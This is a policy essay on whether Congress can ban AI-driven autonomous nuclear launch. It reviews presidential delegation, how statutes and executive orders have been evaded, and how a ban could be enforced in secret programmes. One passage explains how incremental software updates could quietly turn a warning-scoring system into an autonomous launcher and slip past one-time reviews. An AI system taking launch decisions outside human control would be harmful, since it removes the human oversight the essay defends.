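This history shows that presidents believed they could delegate a launch and acted on that belief. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so when a statute forbids it. Congress had not forbidden Eisenhower's instructions, so he was at worst in Jackson's zone of twilight. Congress's silence is also little evidence of consent, since the instructions did not become known until the early 1980s.

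Eisenhower also delegated to people, who, unlike the pre-armed launcher, could stop and question a confusing report. Burr writes that Eisenhower was very confident that his commanders would not overstep the instructions, and that Eisenhower told the Pentagon's deputy secretary to meet them and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit".

A ban that requires a human decision would therefore still let a president who feared a strike on Washington use Eisenhower's method of authorising several commanders in advance to retaliate. Advance authorisation has its own dangers. Kennedy seems to have worried about them during the Cuban missile crisis, when he reportedly had the fuses removed from American missiles in Turkey in case someone fired them without his approval. But keeping this option considerably weakens the constitutional objection, because Congress would leave the country able to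 respond to an attack.

A statute that followed the Office of Senator Slotkin, which wants the decision to remain "solely" with the commander in chief, would also outlaw advance delegation to officers. Deeks and Waxman found many laws that give a military decision to a named official, but none that requires the president to make a particular military decision personally. A drafter who wants the ban to survive a challenge should require a decision by a person with lawful authority and deal with delegation to officers in a separate law, if at all.

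Even then, Deeks and Waxman think a president might be able to override the ban in rare emergencies that threatened the nation's survival. A launcher built for those emergencies would exist the rest of the time too, and engineers might find it hard to ensure that it worked only when the Constitution allowed it. They suggest that Congress forbid spending on developing such a system rather than banning its use. Congress would then be deciding what goes into the arsenal, which even Javits thought it could do.

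Timing therefore matters, because Congress would be declining to create a weapon if it acted before anyone had built the launcher, but restricting one the president already has if it acted afterwards. Deeks and Waxman found only one earlier example of such a restriction, a limit on anti-personnel mines that Congress repealed before it changed what the military did. For software, the difference could be a single connection between a warning program and the system that sends launch orders. The ban on development should cover making that connection, or the president's lawyers will say he is only using equipment Congress has already paid for.

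### How a president could resist

A president who dislikes a ban can sign it instead of vetoing it, and add a signing statement, a document explaining how he interprets the new law. Deeks and Waxman predict that if a ban arrived as part of the annual defence bill, the president would promise to apply it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, and would announce that he has no plans to build an autonomous launch system anyway. Bush used similar language in 2005 about a ban on torture. A signing statement doesn't change the statute, but it shows officials which reading the president expects them to follow. The president doesn't have to say in it when he would consider himself free to depart from the text.

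The president could also accept the ban but interpret it narrowly. He could argue that he decided on the launch when he armed the launcher, or that a later law had lifted the ban. A similar argument succeeded in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). An existing statute forbade the government to detain citizens without an act of Congress, and the Court's leading opinion found that the authorisation of force passed after the September 2001 attacks met this requirement, although it never mentioned detaining citizens. Rudesill notes that the argument was available only because the older statute didn't require Congress to be explicit. If Congress authorised a war in equally broad terms, a president could claim that it had authorised every means of fighting, including the launcher. Drafters can make this claim much harder by stating in the ban that only a later law that refers to it by name can lift it.

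The president has a third way around the ban if it addresses only the Secretary of Defense, as the Coons–Reed bill does. He could argue that the ban doesn't apply to him and give his order directly to STRATCOM's commander. His lawyers would add that Congress names the president when it wants to restrict him. The sponsors could answer that Congress often controls military action through the secretary, for example by requiring the secretary's certification before troops leave South Korea or prisoners leave Guantanamo. That answer is stronger for a ban on building a launcher, which takes the secretary's department years, than for a ban on switching one on.

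Naming the president in the ban would close the gap but make a constitutional fight more likely. It still seems worth doing, because the ban would take so little power from him. Ordering his subordinates to refuse him would be riskier, since many scholars think Congress would intrude on his command by giving military orders directly to officers.

Finally, a president can refuse to comply with a statute. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in autumn 2026, reports that the Trump administration has responded to parts of the previous year's defence act by denying that Congress has the authority to limit it, or by declining to follow them. The article recommends that Congress use its control of funding, its oversight powers and, ultimately, impeachment. These measures could work against a president who was building an automated launcher, but they would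 be too slow to stop him from using it.

### Why no court is likely to decide in time

A court could settle this question, but American judges avoid disputes over war powers. They have dismissed cases because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the dispute was premature, or the question was political. In 1990 members of Congress sued to stop President George H. W. Bush from starting a war with Iraq without congressional approval, and a federal judge dismissed the suit as premature. In 2000 an appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over the bombing of Yugoslavia because they lacked standing. Both suits concerned large, public military operations. A secret launch system would be harder to challenge because a plaintiff would first have to find out that it existed.

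A court willing to hear the case would need weeks, but the president might have only minutes to decide. Mulligan reports that many scholars expect Congress and the president to settle such disputes by negotiation, if they settle them at all. Until then, Pentagon lawyers, programme managers and STRATCOM officers will decide what the ban means in practice. Rudesill claims only that a statute would give the people who keep the weapons better grounds to resist an illegal order, not that it could stop a president determined to launch.

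## How long earlier bans and directives lasted

Congress and presidents have restricted weapons and secret operations many times, and statutes have not always worked better than executive orders. An executive order against assassination has remained in force through nine changes of president. Congress repealed its ban on a type of nuclear research after ten years, and White House staff secretly evaded a congressional ban on aid to Nicaraguan rebels.

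### Three nuclear statutes

In 1993 Congress added the Spratt-Furse amendment to the annual defence act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*, the amendment declared that US policy was not to conduct research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. It also forbade the energy secretary to conduct such research.

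Nobody is known to have broken the ban. But a physicist can't easily prove that a study of small explosions could never lead to a weapon, so the laboratories had reason to avoid the whole subject. In 2003 President George W. Bush's Pentagon complained that the law had "negatively affected" its efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction, according to Kucia's *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2003), a supporter of repeal argued that even a ban limited to development and later stages would continue the "chilling effect".

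Two Democratic senators proposed keeping the prohibition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*, but Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. That November, a few lines in the very large defence act repealed the ban, though the act still required the Energy Department to get Congress's approval before engineering a low-yield weapon.

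The 1992 limit on nuclear testing ended without a vote. Senator Mark Hatfield and his co-sponsors wrote it as a condition on spending. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, began with "Hereafter" and covered "any other fiscal year", so the limit would not expire with that year's funding. It stopped testing for nine months and then allowed up to 15 tests over a little more than three years, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. After 30 September 1996 it banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", according to the pre-2013 wording preserved in the U.S. Code. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, which lifted the ban less than two years after it took full effect.

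American testing didn't resume, though. The last US test was in September 1992, days before the president signed the law, and President Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests it allowed. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered testing to start again, but by the end of that year the United States had not set off a nuclear explosion. The weapons laboratories had learned to check old warheads with computer models and smaller experiments, so they needed explosive tests less. Later presidents also knew that a test would be hard to hide and would encourage other countries to test.

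A ban on autonomous launch with a similar exception would depend on what a foreign government did. It could also depend on what American officials said that government had done in secret, because an automated launch system, unlike an underground nuclear test, produces no seismic waves that would reveal it.

Congress has also required the Air Force to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that members who feared cuts to the force put this minimum into every defence act from fiscal 2017. In December 2025 they wrote it permanently into the part of the US Code on the armed forces, together with a minimum of 450 launch facilities. The yearly rule lasted through three changes of president because a group of legislators cared enough to keep renewing it. The Air Force also wanted to keep its missiles,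 so the requirement was easy to obey. The AI ban's sponsors have no missile bases in their states that depend on the ban, so they would be unwise to count on it being renewed as consistently.

### A spending ban and the officials it missed

In the early 1980s President Ronald Reagan's administration backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress restricted this aid through spending limits called the Boland amendments. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The administration said its purpose was to stop Nicaragua from arming rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued.

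Congress closed that gap in October 1984 by covering the effect of the spending as well as its purpose, much as Schiff's bill covers the "outcome" of using AI. The new text applied to the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, then arranged money and weapons for the contras. They got the money from foreign governments, private donors and the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A lawyer on a White House oversight board concluded that the amendment didn't cover the council because it wasn't an intelligence agency.

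The operation became public in late 1986, shortly after Congress had agreed to fund the contras again. Reagan was president throughout, so the ban never had to survive a change of administration. It failed because people close to him badly wanted to do what it forbade, and its wording let them argue that it didn't apply to them. Bills on autonomous launch that address only the Pentagon leave room for the same argument.

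### Fifty years of the assassination ban

In February 1976, after a Senate committee exposed CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders, President Gerald Ford signed an executive order forbidding government employees to take part in "political assassination". The committee had recommended a criminal statute, but Congress never passed one. Jimmy Carter's version dropped the word "political". Ronald Reagan's 1981 order kept the ban in much the same form, and later presidents left it in place.

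None of the orders defines assassination. Government lawyers have argued that the term doesn't cover killing an enemy in war or in self-defence. In 1986 American aircraft bombed the compound of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Since 2001 presidents of both parties have ordered drone strikes on named people, and in 2020 Trump ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Whether any of these attacks broke the ban depends on how assassination is defined.

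The assassination ban probably still rules out some killings, such as secretly poisoning a foreign politician in peacetime. But presidents have had little reason to repeal it, because their lawyers could interpret it to allow a planned strike. A directive that only humans may make a nuclear "decision" could last fifty years in the same way, with each administration choosing what counts as a decision.

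### Landmines: one rule for exports, another for use

Congress restricted the export of antipersonnel landmines while presidents decided whether American troops could use them. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns against the mines, reports that the United States exported more than 5.6 million of them to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. Exports stopped when a moratorium began on 23 October 1992.

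*S 1276*, a 1993 U.S. Senate bill to impose a three-year moratorium, left little room for interpretation. It provided that "no sale may be made or financed, no transfer may be made" and no export licence issued. Congress extended the moratorium several times, most recently to 2014, according to Human Rights Watch. The moratorium therefore lasted at least 22 years, through three changes of president, without a known breach.

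The rules on use were less stable:

- In 1996 Clinton ended the use of persistent mines, which don't destroy or deactivate themselves, except in the zone between North and South Korea.
- In 2004 George W. Bush extended that ban to Korea from 2010 but kept self-destructing mines.
- In 2014 Barack Obama barred the use of any antipersonnel mine outside the Korean Peninsula.
- In 2020 Trump cancelled Obama's policy and again allowed self-destructing mines anywhere.
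- In 2022 Joe Biden restored most of Obama's limits.
- In 2025 Trump cancelled Biden's.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) traces the changes up to Biden. The Stimson Center, a think tank, counted seven landmine policies between 1996 and the end of Biden's term, including smaller revisions.

In the last three reversals of landmine policy, Trump canceled Obama's policy three years into his first term, Biden canceled Trump's after 17 months in office, and Trump canceled Biden's about ten months into his second term. In 2020 the White House reported a Pentagon finding that Obama's restrictions could put troops at a "severe disadvantage". Bromund (2022) made a similar case against Biden's policy in *The Biden Administration Is Wrong to Abandon Anti-Personnel Landmines*, arguing that mines could reduce American casualties. In a memorandum from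 the Department of War (2025), Trump's new name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier". These reversals were deliberate decisions about a weapon, whereas the nuclear prohibition in NSM-25 appears to have been lost through carelessness.

The reversals also moved decisions about landmines down the chain of command. In 2020 the Department of Defense said that landmine policy, like policy for all other "conventional (non-nuclear) weapons", belonged to the secretary rather than the president. Under Hegseth's interim rules, regional commanders may approve the use of mines and tell him afterwards.

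The restriction on persistent mines survived every reversal of the landmine policy. Hegseth's memorandum still bars their use, as every president's policy since Clinton's has done for most or all of the world. The Pentagon had little reason to fight for persistent mines because it could use self-destructing ones instead. The two types are also easy to distinguish, since engineers can check whether a mine has a self-destruct mechanism.

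### What the landmine record proves

Congress's rule on landmine exports lasted while presidents kept changing the rules on use. That contrast seems to favor statutes, but American conduct varied much less than the policies. US forces scattered 117,634 mines in the 1991 Gulf War. From then until the end of 2024, they are known to have used just one more, in Afghanistan in 2002, although Bush's policy and Trump's first one allowed self-destructing mines. Government auditors found that commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to use mines because they could hinder or injure their own troops. The limits on exports and use both lasted in practice partly because officials had little wish to export or use mines.

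That changed for exports in November 2024, when Biden agreed to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines to slow Russian infantry, which his own 2022 policy forbade. His national security adviser called the transfer a "limited exception" and said the policy remained in force. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, says the transfer broke the 1992 moratorium. If Congress never extended the moratorium beyond 2014, Biden broke only his own policy, which had been the only bar to exports for the previous two years. Exports had also stayed at zero for years before 2022, though there is no clear evidence that a statute required it.

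US use of mines may also have changed. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines concluded that US forces "may have used" air-dropped mines in Iran in March 2026. The finding remains unconfirmed, and the suspected mines were antivehicle mines, which Biden's policy on antipersonnel mines did not cover. If US forces did use them, they did so about three months after Hegseth's memorandum.

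Obama's policy also had a physical effect that could have outlasted it. Batteries in American mines last about 36 years, and his administration decided not to replace them, so the stockpile of some three million mines was due to become unusable by the early 2030s. Trump could cancel the policy in a day, but restarting production to replace expired mines would take years. Similarly, if a policy kept an automated launch system from being built, a later president could cancel the policy quickly but would still need time to build the system.

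### Interrogation: from statute to order and back

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA used waterboarding and other brutal methods on prisoners, with approval from Justice Department lawyers. Congress responded with the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. The act limited the military to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, a public handbook. It also barred every agency, including the CIA, from "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment.

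The Senate had backed the text by 90 votes to 9, more than enough to override a veto. Bush signed it on 30 December 2005 and added a statement that he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. He didn't say that he would disobey the act, and his administration could continue harsh interrogations without openly doing so. In 2007 Justice Department lawyers concluded that six harsh methods, including long sleep deprivation, complied with the act, and the CIA deprived a prisoner of sleep for days that year.

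The two rules allow an unusually direct comparison because the same act contained both. The Field Manual lists what interrogators may do, so a soldier can check whether a method is included. The CIA had only the broader standard, and its lawyers used the leeway it gave them. In 2008 Congress passed a bill to apply the Field Manual to the CIA as well, but Bush vetoed it.

President Obama imposed limits on interrogation by executive order on 22 January 2009, his second full day in office, after Congress had failed to enact them over a veto. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2017), also revoked every conflicting interrogation directive issued since 11 September 2001.

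Senators John McCain, a Republican who had survived torture in Vietnam, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, proposed turning the order into law. Senator Patrick Leahy called it "unfinished business" during the June 2015 debate (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016*, 2015). The advocacy group Human Rights First quoted David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, in support. He thought the harsher methods had done the country far more harm than good. The Senate adopted the amendment 78 to 21. Obama vetoed the first version of that year's defence bill over other provisions, but the version he signed in November included the amendment.

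The new law limited all agencies to the Field Manual, but the defence secretary writes the manual, so Congress restricted what he could put in it. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–92* (2015) requires him to ensure that its methods are lawful and do not involve "the use or threat of force", and to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. A nuclear statute could similarly leave working details to a directive, but a public notice period would be harder to arrange because most launch procedures are secret.

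Just Security argued that the law meant the next president could not "simply overrule" Obama's order. The next president, Trump, had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding. In January 2017 his staff drafted an order that could have reopened the CIA's secret prisons, and McCain responded that the president could sign whatever he liked but the law was the law. Trump never signed the order. He also said publicly that he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, a retired general who opposed torture, so it's hard to know whether the statute or Mattis mattered more.

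Obama's order doesn't show how well such orders last either, because Congress enacted its contents while he was still in office. By the time the next president took over, the policy no longer depended on the order alone.

### The cases side by side

The table counts changes of president only while each rule was in force, up to early December 2026.

| Rule | Instrument | Years in force | Changes of president survived | Known breaches | How it ended |
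|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-yield weapon research | Statute | 1993–2003 | 1 | None | Congress repealed it |
| Nuclear test limit | Statute | 1992–1998 | 1 | None | Foreign tests lifted it |
| At least 400 missiles | Yearly statutes, then a permanent one | Since 2016 | 3 | None | In force |
| Aid to the contras, full ban | Spending limits | 1984–1986 | 0 | Secret supply by White House staff | Congress resumed aid |
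| Assassination | Executive orders | Since 1976 | 9 | Disputed, because the term has no definition | In force |
| Landmine exports | Statute | 1992 to at least 2014 | 3 | None by 2014 | Last extension on record ran to 2014 |
| Persistent landmines | Executive policy | Since 1996 | 5 | None | In force |
| Obama's limits on landmine use | Executive policy | 2014–2020 | 1 | None | Trump cancelled it |
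| Biden's landmine policy | Executive policy | 2022–2025 | 1 | Transfers to Ukraine, which he called an exception | Trump cancelled it |
| Detainee Treatment Act | Statute | Since 2005 | 4 | CIA sleep deprivation, which government lawyers approved | In force |
| Interrogation order | Executive order | 2009–2015 on its own | 0 | None | Congress enacted its contents |
| Interrogation law | Statute | Since 2015 | 3 | None | In force |

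Twelve rules are too few for a reliable average, and several of them concern the same practice. They are also famous, and rules become famous by failing dramatically or lasting a long time, so an obscure directive that a department dropped after two years wouldn't appear here.

"None" in the breaches column means only that no breach has become public. The contra operation stayed largely hidden for about two years and came out partly because Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane. Software is easier to hide than a plane carrying weapons, so a lack of known breaches would be even weaker evidence that an AI rule had been followed.

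The table also can't separate the effect of a statute from the effect of the agreement that produced it. Congress tends to pass a ban when most members and many officials already accept it, so the practice might have stopped without one.

### What the lasting rules had in common

The rules that people kept most faithfully usually named an act that others could check. An inspector can count missiles or look for a self-destruct mechanism, and seismologists can detect a nuclear explosion. A broad standard such as "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" gave lawyers much more room for interpretation. But clear rules don't always last. Obama's limits on landmines were clear, and Trump cancelled them anyway. The assassination ban shows that a vague rule can survive because it rarely constrains presidents. A clear rule is still the better choice for a drafter who wants people to obey it, and not just leave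 it in force.

Support from the people who would have to carry out the forbidden act seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the rule was a statute or an executive policy. The Air Force wanted its missiles, the weapons laboratories found other ways to check their warheads, and senior officers opposed torture. When the Pentagon decided it needed landmines, the presidential policy against them lost its strongest potential defender. STRATCOM's commanders currently endorse human control over nuclear launches, so the AI rule starts with their support.

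Most of the lasting rules also faced little pressure. Reagan's staff broke the contra ban because they cared intensely about the rebels, and Biden made his exception on landmines when a partner was losing ground in a war. Waterboarding is the best counterexample, because Trump wanted to bring it back and didn't. But the statute was clear, his defence secretary agreed with it, and there were weeks to talk him out of the idea. A president who feared a surprise nuclear attack might face an equally clear statute and similar opposition from his generals, but have only an evening to decide whether to switch on a launcher that already existed.

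## Enforcing the rule inside a secret military programme

Although a president could switch on a finished AI launch system within hours, building one would take years and involve engineers, contractors, testers and a budget. The best time to catch a breach is during those years. But almost everyone who could notice one works for the Pentagon or its contractors, holds a security clearance and could go to prison for telling the public, so enforcement consists mostly of insiders checking other insiders.

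### Design review and certification

Under the Coons–Reed bill, the model for the Senate committee's text, the under secretary for research and engineering must verify an autonomous weapon's design before prototyping and again before the military fields it. Secrecy does not prevent these reviews, because the reviewers have clearances. The main weakness is a lack of independence, because the bill replaces the three approvals in Directive 3000.09 with that of the under secretary alone, who answers to the defence secretary. The committee's version may restore the other two approvals, because it would codify the directive's process.

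The under secretary can also waive the updated legal review required before fielding, because of a "real-world conflict" or a "compelling national interest". The waiver is nominally temporary, but it can last "longer than one year" and the bill sets no maximum.

Nuclear weapons also go through a separate safety certification. Long-standing Pentagon standards require positive measures to prevent a deliberate launch that no competent authority has ordered. A certifier could reject the pre-armed launcher on that ground, but if the president had asked for it, the programme's lawyers would reply that he is the competent authority.

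The largest gap is that Coons and Reed exempt non-weapon software from these reviews. Their nuclear ban would still apply if the warning scorer began making launch decisions, but no reviewer would have to check whether it had.

### Operational testing

Testers can find out what a machine does, whatever its designers intended. For example, they could cut the pre-armed launcher's links to Washington during an exercise and see whether it issued a launch order. The Senate text gives this job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the director's office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, which makes the office more independent than the design reviewers.

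In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office sharply, saying it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support. The staffing figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The unit for space and strategic warfare, which would presumably examine nuclear command software, fell from 14 posts to 3, then rose to 9.

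That August, members of both armed services committees objected in a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026). Citing the same audit, they put the original number of posts at 126 and complained that some staff now oversee kinds of warfare they have no expertise in. Congress had told the secretary in the fiscal 2026 defence act to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee is giving the office more work while the Pentagon tries to shrink it. Congress could still restore the money in the 2027 spending bill.

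It is uncertain how far the office can oversee secret programmes. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of classified programmes, and whether the testers need more secure workspace to do it. After the cuts, the staff lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months.

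A programme can also avoid the testers by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects in February 2026, and that auditors identified a concern that the armed services might be using the route to avoid testing. Coons and Reed's proposal would close this gap for the AI weapons it covers by requiring tests "regardless of the acquisition pathway".

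Outsiders can't easily judge how well the office is coping. An official "performing the duties of" the director signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by the end of July the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Having someone try to fool software close to a nuclear launch before it is used seems worth a few months' delay, even though Hegseth has a point that testing delays weapons.

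### Reports to Congress

Congress is supposed to know about even the most secret military projects, known as special access programmes. The defence secretary can waive the usual report on an exceptionally sensitive programme, and then only the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee learn the details. They can't discuss the programme with most colleagues or hire an outside expert to examine the software, though they can try to cut off its funding.

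The Coons–Reed bill requires an annual report "on the administration of this section" until January 2037. It doesn't specify what the report must contain, so a secretary could comply with a page of general assurances. Schiff's stricter bill requires the secretary to review every AI weapon system already in use, attest in writing whether each one complies, and immediately stop using any that he can't vouch for. Knowingly lying to Congress in a required document is a crime, so the secretary has good reason to ask questions before signing. But the same clause lets him submit a justification for "continued use of the system", which contradicts the order to stop. The attestation also covers only weapon systems, so the warning scorer is again exempt.

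Congress can put pressure on officials who don't report by withholding money. S. 4784 would hold back some funds until the Pentagon reports on its plans for the Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which officers could direct nuclear forces if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. As Field notes, the Senate bill also restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. The officials whose travel money it limits include the under secretary for research and engineering, who would run the Coons–Reed reviews. Congress could make part of a nuclear software budget conditional on an AI report in the same way.

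The AI incident repository in the committee's text, or the similar programme in the House bill, could also reveal repeated false alarms from a warning program, if the people running that program reported them.

### Inspectors general and auditors

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records and interview staff in classified programmes. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. Congress must be told, but the investigation still stops. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

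The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress, and the president can't fire its head. Some of its auditors have high clearances. But someone has to suspect a problem before asking for an audit of a hidden programme, and the office can recommend changes but not order them. According to the U.S. Senate letter, by August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 audit of weapons testing.

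### Whistleblowers

An engineer on a secret programme already has access to it, while an outside auditor may be refused it. Federal laws protect service members, civil servants and contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress through secure channels. They don't protect someone who gives classified information to a newspaper, and prosecutors can charge that person under the Espionage Act.

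However, the engineer may not recognise the breach. Secret programmes divide information, so someone who writes the code connecting a warning program to a message system may never learn what the message does. A statute makes reporting easier because the engineer can compare the work with a public text. If the rule were only a classified directive, the Pentagon might already have amended it, and the engineer would be reporting something that was no longer a violation.

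Schiff's bill would set up anonymous and confidential ways to report concerns about military AI, but confidentiality would not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters presumably wanted to stop wrongdoers from using the procedure to protect themselves. Read literally, though, the exception could expose an engineer who reports an illegal launcher while protecting one who reports a minor fault, so it needs rewriting.

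### Punishing forbidden spending

The Antideficiency Act applies to secret spending as well as public spending. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks it can get up to two years in prison, and the agency must report any violation to the president and Congress. Yet no one is known to have gone to prison under the act, which dates from the nineteenth century. When offenders are punished at all, they usually receive a reprimand or lose pay.

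In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantanamo in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money on such transfers without 30 days' notice, and the administration gave none. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken both that restriction and the Antideficiency Act. The administration disagreed, partly on constitutional grounds, and nobody faced charges. A president who had approved an AI launch system would probably make the same constitutional argument.

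Markey and Lieu's 2023 bill fits the act fairly well because it denies federal funds for an autonomous launch. The Coons–Reed clause says only that the secretary "may not use" the technology, so prosecutors would have more trouble treating a breach as forbidden spending. Under either wording, prosecutors work for the president, who could pardon anyone they charged. A later administration might still prosecute, since the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, unless the president had already issued a pardon.

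### Military discipline

A colonel who connected the warning scorer to the launch-order network in violation of a lawful regulation could face a court-martial, just as a missile officer could for breaking the two-person rule. The charge can carry up to two years' confinement, and military courts can close their hearings to protect secrets. Military discipline can therefore be enforced in classified programmes, but commanders usually start the process, and the commander may have ordered the connection. Most of the civilians who write and buy the software are outside military law.

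Military discipline also works against people who refuse orders. Service members must presume that an order is lawful, and they risk punishment if they refuse one that turns out to be. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually forced him out. Unlike Hering, an officer who refused to install a banned launcher could cite a statute, which would help at a court-martial but might not protect the officer's chances of promotion.

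### Why almost nobody could sue

A federal court will hear a case only from a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who has suffered or is about to suffer a specific injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A launcher that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers everybody, so judges would treat the danger as a generalized grievance that no particular citizen can bring to court.

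Secrecy makes standing even harder to establish. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law they believed the government was using against them. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their calls, and the government didn't have to say whether it was. Someone suing over a secret launcher would face the same difficulty. In 1981 the Court rejected a Hawaiian peace group's demand that the Navy assess the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons near Pearl Harbor. The Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it stored any there, so the Court held that a trial could not establish whether the Navy had complied with the law.

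Individual members of Congress usually fail too. A whole chamber may have a better chance in a dispute over money. In 2020 an appeals court allowed the House to sue over spending on Trump's border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling after the dispute became moot. That leaves people and companies the government has hurt directly, such as an officer convicted for refusing an order or a company that has lost its contracts.

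### Why software is harder to police than hardware

A software update can create a doomsday machine without visible work, whereas building one out of hardware would require people to run cables, install equipment and explain the work to maintenance crews. Suppose the program that scores warnings sends its estimate to an analyst's screen. An update makes it also send every score above 95 per cent to the program that drafts launch messages, and a later update removes the button an officer used to approve those messages. Each change might look to its programmer like a way to save time, but together they turn a decision-support system into an autonomous launch system.

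A one-time review will miss later changes to a system. Under the Coons–Reed bill, a verification lasts three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant". The testing office can demand new tests when the software changes, but it has to find out about the change first. Schiff's bill requires a new review if changes to the algorithms, the mission or the expected enemy countermeasures are material. That is safer but awkward for machine learning, because if engineers retrained a model every month, either it would need constant reviews or lawyers would have regular opportunities to call the changes immaterial.

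Shared networks make the problem worse. Satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also detect the missiles that conventional air defences try to shoot down, and some communication systems carry both nuclear and ordinary traffic. A team could update the software for a conventional war without realising that a nuclear conference call relies on its output. According to MeriTalk, the House bill would also speed the approval of new models for the Pentagon's common AI platforms. If the briefing writer ran on one of those platforms, its language model might change without anyone at STRATCOM having asked for it.

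Connections between systems would be easier to police than the AI models themselves. Congress could forbid any automatic path from warning or planning software to the equipment that sends launch orders, and require engineers to enforce the separation with hardware. An inspector could then check that separation without understanding the neural network. The process would be slower because a person would have to carry information between the two systems, but the rule is meant to require that human involvement.

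### Locks on the weapons

Physical locks have enforced nuclear rules for decades. When members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960, they found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with little more than a lone American sentry to stop someone from taking off with them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These stopped an unauthorised pilot from detonating a bomb, so enforcement no longer depended on discovering the breach in time.

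The people in charge of a lock can defeat it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros because it feared that a real code would delay a launch. He said crews had to check that the dials still showed zeros, and that this went on until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair had first-hand experience, but the denial is specific, and no public document has settled the matter. His account is at least plausible, because the command prioritized the "always" half of the always/never requirement, which a lock makes harder to meet.

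For AI, the equivalent precaution is to keep launch codes out of any place where software can read or generate them. A pre-armed launcher would then be useless unless officials gave it the codes in advance. That handover would involve several people, who would find it difficult to describe as a routine update. Where the codes are kept is also much easier to inspect than a "decision". The rule would have to require that people outside the force that wants a fast launch hold the codes, or what Blair described could happen again.

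### Suppliers that refuse

An AI company can refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes, as Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance didn't mention nuclear launch. The weapons term would probably have covered a pre-armed launcher, but not software that scores warnings or drafts briefings.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in California and one in Washington, alleging unlawful retaliation after the government moved to end some of the company's contracts and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In June MeriTalk reported that the California judge had temporarily barred the Pentagon from applying the designation, but the appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend it. Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation. One of the three appeals judges seemed sharply critical of the Pentagon's position, while the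 other two were sceptical of some of Anthropic's claims. The courts had not made a final ruling, and conflicting decisions could send the dispute to the Supreme Court.

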